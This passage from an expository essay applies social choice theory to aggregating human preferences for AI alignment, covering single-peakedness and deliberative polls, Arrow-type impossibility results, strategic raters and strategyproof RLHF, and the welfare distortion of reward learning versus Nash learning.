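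Some choices allow a mixture without any gamble. Brandl and Brandt point out that the proportions can be shares of money or time instead of probabilities, as when delegates combine several proposed budgets into one. An AI system could similarly give different regions or periods to different ways of life, except where one group's choice affects everyone.

Whether idealized people would accept a single irreversible draw depends mostly on how bad the worst result would be. If A, B and C were all good futures, most people might accept the draw as a fair way to settle a disagreement. If 30% regarded C as a catastrophe, even a 10% chance of it could be intolerable. The maximal lottery would be the same in both cases because it uses only the majority margins. Designers could first exclude any future that enough people found unacceptable, but they would need to know more than how people rank the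 futures.

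## Whether reflection makes value orderings easier to aggregate

An AI system acting on idealized values would not need a lottery if reflection removed the majority cycles. Unanimity would remove them, but so would a much weaker structure in people's rankings that still lets them disagree about what is best.

A profile is *single-peaked* if the alternatives can be placed on a line, called an axis, so that each person likes them less the further they lie to either side of that person's favourite. The condition doesn't restrict how a person compares alternatives on opposite sides of their favourite. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes an equivalent test: rankings have no valleys, meaning that nobody ranks an alternative below two others that lie on either side of it.

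Suppose a town must choose between coal, gas and wind power, which run in that order from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive. Of the residents, 45% rank them coal, gas, wind; 40% rank them wind, gas, coal; and 15% rank them gas, wind, coal. Gas beats coal by 55% to 45% and wind by 60% to 40%, and wind beats coal by 55% to 45%. Majority rule therefore ranks them gas, wind, coal, even though 85% of residents belong to two camps with exactly opposite rankings.

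By Black's theorem, majority voting produces no cycles when an odd number of people have single-peaked rankings. If people are lined up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats every other alternative. Against any alternative to its left, it gets the votes of the middle person and everyone to that person's right, which is a majority, and the same argument works on the other side. People's rankings of any three alternatives are also single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two and they can't form a cycle. Any longer cycle would include three alternatives that form a cycle, so those can't occur either.

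If every profile that could occur were single-peaked on the same axis, majority voting would satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. Idealized people would only have to agree on how to arrange the futures along that axis, not on which future is best.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

Discussion might produce this kind of order. People who talk about energy may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and pollution, learn where each option falls on that scale, and rank the options by their distance from the balance they prefer. The philosopher Christian List calls this *meta-agreement*, because people agree on what the dispute is about but not on the answer. People could also reach this order with less thought, by copying the rankings of politicians they identify with.

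*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, bring the participants together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to competing experts, and then interview them again. The polls covered thirteen issues, each with three to five options. Six polls were about electricity in Texas, and the other three were about the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and tax sharing around New Haven, Connecticut.

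For each issue, List and colleagues found the axis that fitted the most people and recorded the share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on it. This share, which they call S, equals 1 when everyone fits, but it cannot fall to zero. With k options and no ties, any axis fits 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings, and the best axis must fit at least as large a share of participants as the average axis. S is therefore at least 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four and 2/15 with five. The fasting raters have an S of 0.75, because putting B in the middle leaves out only the 25% who rank it last.

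| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average S before | Average S after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 (electricity policies, tax sharing) | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 (goals for electricity supply) | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 (airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy) | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 |
| All | 13 | 0.506 | 0.607 | +0.101 |

The pattern remains when List and colleagues adjust for the number of options. The increase was statistically significant, by a rough test, for nine of the thirteen issues. The largest increase was for tax sharing, where S rose from 0.515 to 0.803.

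S also rose more among participants who had learned more. For the ten issues with enough factual questions, List and colleagues divided people by how much they knew at the end of the weekend. The better informed had the larger gain on all ten issues, with an average rise of 0.147 compared with 0.052 among the rest. On the three high-attention issues, S rose by 0.081 among the better informed but fell by 0.106 among the others. This suggests that people were not just copying politicians, although nobody assigned participants at random to learn more.

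Agreement about what to do fell on nine of the thirteen issues, so growing agreement does not explain the increases. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the results. In one Texas poll, conservation's share of first choices dropped from 72% to 35%, while S rose from 0.374 to 0.496.

An experiment within the New Haven poll helps separate the effect of discussion from everything else that happened between the interviews. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned half of the small groups to discuss the airport first and the other half tax sharing. On tax sharing, each half's gain in S came largely or entirely in the period when it discussed tax sharing. The participants were the same as in the larger study, so the experiment helps explain one of that study's results but does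 not replicate it.

The polls can't show that discussion removes majority cycles, because every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after discussion. Even after the weekend, about 37% of participants' rankings did not fit the best axis on the average low-attention issue.

The best axis also changed on eight of the thirteen issues, and not always in the same way. Three of the Texas companies asked about the same four options. Two of their samples shared a best axis before the discussions, but all three had different ones afterwards. The differences may be small, since a second axis can fit almost as many people as the best one. Still, if separate societies each became more orderly along a different axis, their combined orderings might be no easier to aggregate.

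### How far a weekend resembles idealization

Deliberative polls aim at something close to an idealized ordering. Farrar and colleagues describe them as measuring the opinions people would hold "if they knew and thought more". Their small groups are also a modest version of Yudkowsky's idea that people should grow up farther together. Participants learned, answering an average of about 67% of factual questions correctly, up from 45%.

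But two days of discussion is far less than Yudkowsky had in mind, and participants aren't asked which of their desires they would disown. The organizers also chose the options. In New Haven, only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part, so the participants may have been unusually willing to listen to others.

List and colleagues expect S to approach 1 as people deliberate more, with smaller gains along the way. The results for the British monarchy fit this prediction poorly. Although the public had argued about the issue for years, S was 0.651 before the weekend and 0.647 after it, both slightly below the minimum for rankings without ties. Among the better-informed participants, however, it rose from 0.713 to 0.802. Perhaps S depends on how well people have thought about an issue, not how long it has been in the news. We cannot tell from the data whether S would keep rising or level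 off well below 1.

Later work consists mostly of simulations. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) found that discussion tends to bring simulated rankings closer to being *single-plateaued*, a version of single-peakedness that allows ties at the top. But when the simulated people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create irrational group preferences. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, replicated some of these results and objected that the model doesn't represent meta-agreement. In Sahrani's own model, people can revise both their own views and their beliefs about where each candidate stands, and cycles become rarer.

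A good idealization procedure would presumably make people less stubborn, but early speakers could still have more influence than later ones. Braun, Rafiee Rad and Roy show in *Anchoring as a structural bias of deliberation* that this can happen even when everyone is fully rational. If an AI system simulated humanity's discussions, the resulting value ordering might depend on who spoke first in the simulation.

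The point at which reflection stops could also matter. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) points out that people who revise their rankings by swapping neighbouring alternatives can start and finish with single-peaked rankings but lose that property on the way. For example, someone might move from coal, gas, wind to wind, gas, coal by raising wind to second place, then to first, and then swapping coal and gas. Gas is last in both intermediate rankings, so neither is single-peaked on an ordering that places gas between coal and wind.

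No experiment on AI-assisted discussion appears to have tested whether rankings become more single-peaked. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charities. Participants preferred having a language model as facilitator, but it did not significantly increase consensus. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had some participants reflect with an AI system before a group discussion and recorded their certainty, preparedness, understanding and empathy.

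### Futures with many dimensions

Whole futures differ in many ways at once, so they are harder to arrange along a single line than electricity policies are. Suppose an AI system must choose among three plans for dividing the world's spare resources between wilderness, science and art. Three groups of equal size each want the largest possible share for a different one of these uses.

| Plan | Wilderness | Science | Art |
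|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Y | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Z | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The wilderness group ranks the plans X, Z, Y; the science group ranks them Y, X, Z; and the art group ranks them Z, Y, X. Two thirds of people prefer X to Z, two thirds prefer Z to Y, and two thirds prefer Y to X. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each group's values are simple and consistent.

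The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when alternatives differ along several dimensions, one can usually withstand every majority only if people's views balance around it. Each person who doesn't already consider it ideal must be paired with another who wants to move in exactly the opposite direction. A small change in one person's views can upset this balance. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that without it, a series of majority votes can lead from any alternative to any other, assuming that each person prefers alternatives closer to their own ideal point.

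This can happen quickly with the three groups. Two thirds prefer a plan that gives half the resources to science and half to art over an equal division. Two thirds then prefer a plan that gives 90% to science, 10% to wilderness and nothing to art over the half-and-half plan. List and colleagues likewise note that in models with ideal points, single-peakedness is guaranteed to prevent cycles only if there is one dimension.

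A second dimension can break single-peakedness even when everyone agrees about it. Suppose Ann ranks four futures A, D, B, C and Bob ranks them C, D, B, A. B and D are both compromises, so any axis that fits must place them between A and C. Ann and Bob agree that D is the better compromise. But if D lies on A's side of B, then B is between D and C, and Bob ranks it below both. If D lies on C's side of B, then B is between A and D, and Ann ranks it below both. Single-peakedness rules out both cases, so no axis fits the two rankings. Two people alone can't produce a majority cycle, but Black's theorem wouldn't apply to any population that included Ann and Bob.

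### Narrower domains that still produce a dictator

Ruling out many profiles is not always enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions of the theorem replace unrestricted domain with weaker conditions. Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite published an influential version in 1979.

Their condition uses two definitions. A pair of alternatives is *trivial* if every permitted ordering ranks it the same way. Three alternatives are a *free triple* if each person may rank them in any order, regardless of how others rank them. The condition requires at least two non-trivial pairs. It also requires that a chain of free triples connect any two non-trivial pairs, with neighbouring triples in the chain sharing a pair.

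Arrow's theorem then applies within each free triple, so any rule that satisfies unanimity and IIA and always produces an ordering has a dictator over those three alternatives. Neighbouring triples share a pair, so they must have the same dictator, because two different dictators could rank that pair in opposite ways and only one could prevail. Repeating this argument along the chains of triples shows that the same person is the dictator over every non-trivial pair.

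Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite studied preferences over public goods, which everyone shares. They assumed that each person prefers more of every good and has continuous, convex preferences. Convexity means roughly that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes. These assumptions exclude a great many orderings, but Arrow's conclusion still holds.

Reflection might produce this kind of agreement. Suppose everyone comes to value wilderness, science and art and always prefers more of each. They will agree that a future with more of all three is better. But consider three futures that each devote 60% of resources to a different good and 20% to each of the others. People can rank these in any order, depending on how much weight they give each good, so the three futures are a free triple. Agreement about what is valuable doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem if people may still weigh those values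 differently.

Arrow's theorem assumes that each person's ordering can vary independently of everyone else's. If idealized people influenced one another enough, some combinations of orderings might be impossible, and the theorem might no longer apply. The theorem also relies on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is hard to defend as a requirement for idealized values.

### Moral views that move apart

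Reflection could also increase disagreement. Many people believe both that they should do as much good as possible and that they should respect individual rights, but have never worked out what to do when these conflict. Two such people may agree about most practical questions. If one then settles every conflict in favour of overall welfare and the other in favour of rights, they will disagree more as each becomes more consistent.

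Agreement about first choices fell in the deliberative polls, which fits this concern, though those polls were about public policy and did not ask people to develop a moral theory. Other evidence counts against it. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, analyse America in One Room, an experiment with more than 500 registered voters. The most polarizing proposals generally lost support, often from the party that had favoured them, according to Levine's summary, *the “America in One Room” experiment*. *Deliberative Distortions?* finds that whether groups polarize or become more alike depends on how organizers design the discussion.

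Greater disagreement doesn't necessarily produce cycles. If everyone belonged to one of two camps, each with a single shared ordering, the larger camp would win every vote, and its ordering would be consistent. Cycles require at least three different orderings. Principled people may add to the variety of orderings, because they sometimes rank a compromise below both extremes. An opponent of eating meat might rank abolition first, no change second and kinder farms last, for fear that kinder farms would make people comfortable with killing animals.

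Designers could choose an idealization procedure because it produces single-peaked orderings, but they would face an objection that List (2017) discusses in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*. The political theorist David van Mill argues that open discussion may leave the paradoxes in place, while rules strict enough to remove them may undermine people's freedom and equality.

Abundance might resolve some disagreements that reflection doesn't. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, observes that two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. Given enough resources, extrapolated humanity could therefore be satisfied while still disagreeing. This works for people who want something for themselves, but more resources would not satisfy someone who thinks nobody should eat meat.

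### How much narrowing would be enough

Majority voting can avoid cycles even if idealized people don't rank all possible futures along a single axis. In 1966 Sen proved that majorities never form a cycle among an odd number of people whose rankings have no ties, provided the rankings satisfy *value restriction*. This condition requires that every set of three alternatives include one that nobody ranks first among the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Which of these holds can differ from one set of three to the next. If value restriction held for every profile that idealization might produce, majority voting would avoid Arrow's impossibility, and a single set of scores could match all the majority verdicts for a given profile.

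If the condition nearly holds, cycles are less likely but still possible. In a million random profiles, List and colleagues found that a Condorcet winner was more likely when S was higher. But no value of S below 1 guarantees one. Suppose 49.5% of people rank A, B, C, another 49.5% rank B, C, A, and 1% rank C, A, B. The first two groups are single-peaked with B in the middle, so S is 0.99. Yet A beats B by 50.5% to 49.5%, B beats C by 99% to 1%, and C beats A by 50.5% to 49.5%.

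The size of the majorities matters as much as the number of exceptions. If every majority among the people who fit the axis has a margin larger than the number of people who don't fit, the exceptions cannot reverse any of them. In a town of 100 people divided over coal, gas and wind as above, the narrowest margin is 10 votes, so nine newcomers could not create a cycle, whatever their rankings. When a group has to choose only one option, a Condorcet winner, which beats each of the others by majority vote, is enough, even if the other options form a cycle.

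Other problems remain even when a profile is perfectly single-peaked. A Bradley–Terry fit still follows the Borda count, which can reject a majority's first choice, as in Maskin's example, where the rankings were single-peaked. Designers would have to use majority voting to benefit from Black's theorem. The rankings were also single-peaked, on the axis D, D′, E, E′, F′, F, in the example where a linear reward model contradicted the unanimous preference of three raters. Sen's liberal paradox also remains, because Prude's and Lewd's rankings are both single-peaked with "Prude reads it" in the middle.

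## Strategic raters and manipulation of the extrapolation

The rules discussed so far use people's answers as given. A rater who knows how a developer will combine the answers can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved that almost no voting rule prevents this.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

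A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a winner they like better by reporting a false ranking, whatever everyone else reports. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a single winner, accept every combination of rankings and allow at least three alternatives to win. No such rule is strategyproof unless it has a dictator, someone whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

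The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example using the Borda count, the rule that a standard reward model follows. One voter ranks four alternatives y, x, z, w; six rank them x, z, w, y; and eight rank them z, x, y, w. With honest ballots, z beats x by 37 points to 36. If the first voter instead reports x, y, w, z, then x beats z by 37 to 36, which is the result that voter prefers.

Strategyproofness makes a rule consistent between profiles, much as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) does in Arrow's theorem. Suppose x wins, and Ann then changes her ranking without moving anything from below x to above it. A strategyproof rule must still pick x, because if y won instead, Ann could gain by misreporting in one of the two profiles. If she originally preferred y to x, she could have gained by reporting the new ranking. If she originally preferred x to y, she still does,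 and can gain by reporting the old one.

Allowing a rule to use chance helps only a little. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) showed that any such rule, if strategyproof, must be a lottery over rules that each either can be influenced by only one person or restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of alternatives. One such lottery draws a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite response.

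### Averages and medians

Suppose three raters are choosing how cautious a chatbot should be. Their ideal values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and each prefers results closer to their ideal. Averaging honest reports gives 0.5, but the third rater can raise the average to 0.9 by reporting 2.1. Limiting reports to between 0 and 1 reduces the gain but doesn't remove it, because a report of 1 still raises the average to 0.53.

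The median of the honest reports is 0.4. The third rater can't move it closer to their ideal of 0.9, because any report above 0.4 leaves it unchanged and any report below 0.4 lowers it. The first rater, whose ideal is below 0.4, can't improve the result by misreporting either, and the second already has their ideal. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median rules of this kind are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, which reflection might or might not make them. The drawback is that the median ignores how far the other reports are from it, so it would still be 0.4 if the third rater's ideal were 0.5.

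### Strategyproof RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k raters whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. Each rater compares n fixed pairs of responses, with choice probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. A dishonest rater picks false weights and answers as someone with those weights would. Raters care about how the trained model behaves, and the developer wants to maximize their average reward. A method is strategyproof if honest answers give each rater at least as high an expected reward as any false weights would, whatever the other raters do.

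Existing methods fail this test. Suppose rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about courtesy. Response a scores 1/2 on both, while response b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on courtesy. A method that maximizes total reward picks a, because its total is 1 and b's is 3/4. If rater 1 pretends to dislike courtesy as much as they like detail, a's apparent total falls to 1/2 while b's stays at 3/4, so the method picks b. Rater 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater.

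A single rater can also make the result almost worthless to everyone by falsely reporting a strong preference for a feature that nobody cares about. The proof's example works only because the honest raters' preferences, added together, are no stronger than the strongest preference one rater may report.

A fully strategyproof method can perform poorly in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, its average reward can fall short of the best possible by at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where each rater's favourite response is worth 1. It can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average, which is a third with three raters and 1% with 100, and more data does not raise this limit.

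Suppose each of k raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. They all rank the same compromise second, at just under 1, so its average reward is almost 1. By Gibbard's 1978 theorem, a strategyproof method either follows one rater, which gives an average of about 1/k, or chooses between two fixed responses, or picks randomly between such rules. Each fixed pair contains only two of the responses that could be the compromise, so with enough candidates there are some that the method almost never chooses.

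According to the paper's abstract, any strategyproof method "must perform k-times worse than the optimal policy", but the theorem applies only to the worst case. For example, if all the raters have the same favourite, following any one of them is best for everyone.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under an extra assumption.

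1. Fit separate weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each rater's fitted weights, mark out a confidence set of the weights that remain plausible given the answers.
3. Take one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and find the median weight on each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination.
4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

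The assumption is that policies can set the average level of each feature anywhere within its range, independently of the others. If the median weights are known exactly, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if the weight is negative. Each feature is then decided by a separate majority vote between two options, which is strategyproof. But features often can't be set independently. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, points out that a very helpful response may necessarily involve some risk of harm.

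With d features, the most a rater can gain by lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ, proportional to

κ √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ measures how well that rater's comparisons cover everything the policies could do. Collecting four times as many comparisons roughly halves the bound. Some incentive to exaggerate remains, because noise can make a weak preference look like its opposite, and overstating the preference guards against this.

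A second theorem says that if everyone is honest, the method's shortfall from the best possible average reward is at most a constant times

√(d log(k/δ)/k) + c k √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where c measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second, so the number of comparisons per rater must grow faster than k².

In the proof, the first term depends on the median of many raters' weights being close to the average, which is not true in general. Suppose there are three features, each adjustable from −1 to 1, and equal numbers of raters have the weights (1, 1, −3), (1, −3, 1) and (−3, 1, 1). The median weight on every feature is 1, so the method sets all three features to 1, and every rater gets a reward of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Setting them all to −1 would give every rater a reward of 1. The method therefore overrules a unanimous preference,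 and adding more raters or comparisons would not correct this. The guarantee holds if each weight has the same mean and median in the population, as it would if the weights were distributed symmetrically.

Developers could instead pay raters to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that elicit truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

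### Influencing the evidence

If a procedure computes idealized orderings from the people themselves, nobody submits a report, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply directly. But Gibbard derived it from a broader theorem about *game forms*, which are procedures whose outcome depends on people's actions, whether or not those actions are votes. An action is *dominant* for someone if it serves them at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else does. He showed that with three or more possible outcomes, only a dictatorial game form guarantees everyone a dominant action whatever their preferences.

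*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies Gibbard's work to a robot that watches several people act, infers what they value and then tries to maximize their total reward. One common inference method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose there are three people, and two of them give demonstrations that sum to 0.6. If the third wants the robot to do 0.9, they should demonstrate 2.1, which is three times 0.9 minus 0.6. The paper shows that a computer can find the best false demonstration quickly, so people can't be counted on to be honest just because the calculation is too hard. It also cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks.

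However, someone who pretends to love mathematics videos to influence an AI system may have to sit through a lot of them. Fickinger and colleagues consider rewards that are whole numbers from 0 to M. People have no reason to pretend if they give their own conduct more than M times the weight they give to what the robot does later. For a single choice, this is because a person who pretends loses at least one unit of reward from their own conduct and can gain at most M from the robot's. The earlier *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the demonstration matters little enough compared with the result, the only manipulation-proof rules without chance are dictatorships and rules with two outcomes.

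An AI system that acts on humanity's extrapolated values is closer to the second case, because the whole future is at stake. Most people would have little reason to pretend, since one person among eight billion would rarely change the outcome. A government or mass movement that could change how millions of people behave would have much more reason to do so.

A good idealization procedure would not assume that people's behaviour reflects their values. *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that infers a preference for Doritos from what someone eats, although the person would rather eat healthier food. A procedure that can correct for habits might also correct for deliberate misrepresentation, but people who misrepresent their values can adapt to the procedure. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the same problem in content moderation, where users rewrite posts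 to get them through a filter. Designers could use only evidence from before people knew about the procedure, though Yudkowsky's proposal has been public since 2004.

### Changing oneself beforehand

Even if a procedure could read minds perfectly, people could still influence the extrapolation by changing the minds it reads. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve but wishes he hated nobody. If Fred learns that extrapolation would remove his hatred, he could try to become someone who endorses that hatred. A religious community could likewise raise its children never to doubt their faith. In both cases, people act on their present values to stop reflection from replacing them.

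This works only if idealized orderings depend on where people start. Changing oneself could achieve a great deal if early convictions determine which arguments people later find persuasive, but it would achieve nothing if everyone who learned enough and thought well enough reached the same values. A procedure could try to undo strategic changes, but someone who adopts a faith strategically may come to believe it sincerely.

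### Choosing the procedure and who counts

The median doesn't protect against changes in who is counted. Adding two people with an ideal value of 0.9 to the three raters above moves the median from 0.4 to 0.9. Designers would have to decide whether to count children, people not yet born or animals. A group could also increase its share by having more children.

People would also have to choose an idealization procedure. They would make these decisions with their present preferences, since the decisions come before any idealization. If they voted among three or more procedures, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply. A yes-or-no vote on one proposal avoids the theorem but gives a lot of power to whoever writes the proposal.

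People can steer the choice of procedure only if they can predict what each procedure would produce. Most people couldn't, but a developer with a capable AI system might run several extrapolations privately and then argue for the procedure whose result it liked best. Committing to a procedure before running any of them would prevent this.

### How much control the theorem requires

If each person could make their idealized ordering whatever they chose, it would in effect be a ballot, which they would use to serve their present preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would then apply unchanged.

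Gibbard's broader theorem requires much less control. It assumes that people's actions can together lead to at least three outcomes, and that no one person can force whichever of those outcomes they choose. It also assumes that people's present preferences among the outcomes could be anything, and that people care only about the outcome, not about which actions they take. Under these conditions, at least one person has some possible preferences for which no action is best regardless of what the others do.

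The theorem does not measure how much anyone could gain by manipulating the procedure. If each of the three raters could shift the procedure's estimate of their ideal by at most 0.05, no single rater could move the average by more than 0.017. Among eight billion people, one person's shift from 0.9 to 2.1 would move the average by less than a billionth. One person's effect could be larger if the system had to choose between distinct futures and the result was nearly tied.

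Designers could remove this control by fixing the evidence, the procedure and the list of people before anyone could respond. That would prevent manipulation by making the designers the dictator in Gibbard's sense.

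## Welfare lost when only rankings are known

Even honest raters can lead a developer to the wrong response, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 51% of people value response x at 0.01 and response y at 0, while the other 49% value y at 1 and x at 0. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, x wins. But the average person gets 0.0051 from x and 0.49 from y, so y produces about 96 times as much welfare.

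More votes would not reveal the mistake. If the 51% instead valued x at 1 and the 49% valued y at 0.01, the votes would be the same, but x would produce about 104 times as much welfare as y. No voting rule can distinguish these two populations, so none can reliably pick the better response. A coin toss gives about half the best possible welfare in both cases, but the more alternatives there are, the worse a purely random choice can do.

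### Distortion and noisy answers

The *distortion* of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half of what was possible. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced this measure for voting rules in 2006, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies it to training on human feedback.

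They assume that each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and that these numbers are comparable between people. The choice of zero matters because distortion is a ratio. Adding 1 to all the utilities in the first example would leave everyone's preferences unchanged but reduce the ratio from 96 to about 1.5.

In the model, each person chooses between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times the difference in that person's utilities replacing the difference in scores. The parameter β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. If β is 4.6, people choose a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99% of the time, but choose one with utility 0.01 over one with utility 0 only about 51% of the time.

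These errors help the developer. In the first population, the 51% who barely prefer x split almost evenly, while nearly all of the 49% vote for y, so y wins with 73% of the vote. In the second population, x wins with 74%. The developer can now tell from the vote shares which group cares more, because people make more mistakes when a choice is close. This advantage disappears as people become more accurate. If β were above about 391, people would notice a difference of 0.01 more than 98% of the time, and x would win in the first population again.

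Raters' errors reveal the strength of their preferences only if the error rate depends on how close the choice is. If a rater answers 5% of questions carelessly, whatever the stakes, those errors reveal nothing about strength. The model also assumes the same β for everyone, so a person who chooses more consistently appears to care more.

### The best possible guarantee

Noisy answers still don't always identify the best response. Halpern and colleagues point out that two populations can produce the same vote shares but differ in total welfare, unless the probability of choosing one response over another rises linearly with the difference in their utilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this probability follows an S-shaped curve, so the problem remains.

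Gölz and colleagues use this curve to construct a population for which every method does badly. Suppose β is 4.6 and response a is worth 1 to about 2.3% of people and 0 to everyone else. Each of the many other responses is worth 0 to the 2.3% and 0.01 to everyone else. The large group's slight preference exactly offsets the small group's strong one, so people split evenly on every pair of responses. The average utility is 0.0229 for a and 0.0098 for any other response. A method that uses one comparison from each person can pick a only by chance, so it usually achieves less than half of the best possible welfare.

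The ratio of 2.34 between these averages comes from the shape of the curve. A difference of 0.01 moves the probability of a choice by about 1.15 percentage points, or 115 points per unit of utility. A difference of 1 moves it by only 49 points. Vote shares therefore give small differences up to 2.34 times as much weight, per unit of utility, as the largest difference. For any β, this factor is

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

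which is close to β/2 when β is large. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many responses.

Nash learning, which trains a model to produce responses that win pairwise votes against any rival, achieves exactly this guarantee. On average, the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest welfare. Vote shares can overstate the Nash policy's utility relative to its rival's by at most a factor of D, so its average utility is at least 1/D of the highest-welfare policy's.

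Standard reward learning has a weaker guarantee. It ranks responses by how well they do against the responses in the data, so the proof has to compare the best response with a typical one, and the typical one with the winner. Each step can lose a factor of D, so the distortion is at most D², which grows with the square of β. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion grows at least as fast as β. Their formulas give the following values.

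| Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | β | Distortion of Nash learning | Range for the distortion of standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.1 to 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.1 to 12.0 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 6.91 | 11.7 to 47.7 |

These are worst cases, and a real population could do much better. Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 "quite reasonable" as a worst-case guarantee.

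### When the model must stay close to its starting point

Those bounds for reward learning assume no limit on how far training can move the model. Gölz and colleagues show that with such a limit, the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays at D.

The problem arises when the comparisons involve responses that the model rarely gives. Suppose 96% of people value a favourite response at 1, a passable response at 0.2 and a niche response at 0. The other 4% value the niche response at 1 and the other two at 0. With β at 4.6, the passable response wins 4.4% of its comparisons with the favourite, and the niche response wins 4.9%. If nearly all the comparisons involve the favourite, the niche response scores higher than the passable one.

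This does harm when the model can't learn to give the favourite. If the starting model almost never gives it and the limit prevents much change, training mostly shifts the model from the passable response to the niche one. The passable response is worth nearly five times as much on average (0.192 against 0.04) and would win 69% of direct comparisons with the niche response, but those comparisons have little effect on the fit because they are rare in the data.

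Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper that shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier one. They analyse a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the rewards can be, and find that it comes close to the best possible average utility when the responses in the training data have the same distribution as the starting model's output. Some loss is unavoidable when the distributions differ, but they describe it as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can therefore avoid much of this loss by collecting comparisons among the starting model's own responses.

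### Asking people for more

When each person gives a single comparison, the lower bound of D applies to every method. When each person gives two or more, Gölz and colleagues prove it only for rules that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. These rules include standard reward learning and Nash learning. A rule outside this group might do better by using the connections between one person's answers.

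In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study what a developer can learn from very few answers per person. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that each person's weight vector has length 1, and that the developer can ask people to compare responses that differ in any direction in feature space. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest total welfare, even if nobody makes mistakes.

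Each answer defines a direction, from the rejected response to the chosen one. If the questions cover all directions evenly, one person's answers would average to the direction of that person's weights, because the components pointing to either side of it cancel. Averaging one answer each from many people therefore gives the direction of the population's average weights.

This doesn't contradict the example of x and y, in which no rule could find the better response. The method sets the length of everyone's weights to 1, which assumes how strongly each person cares overall instead of measuring it.

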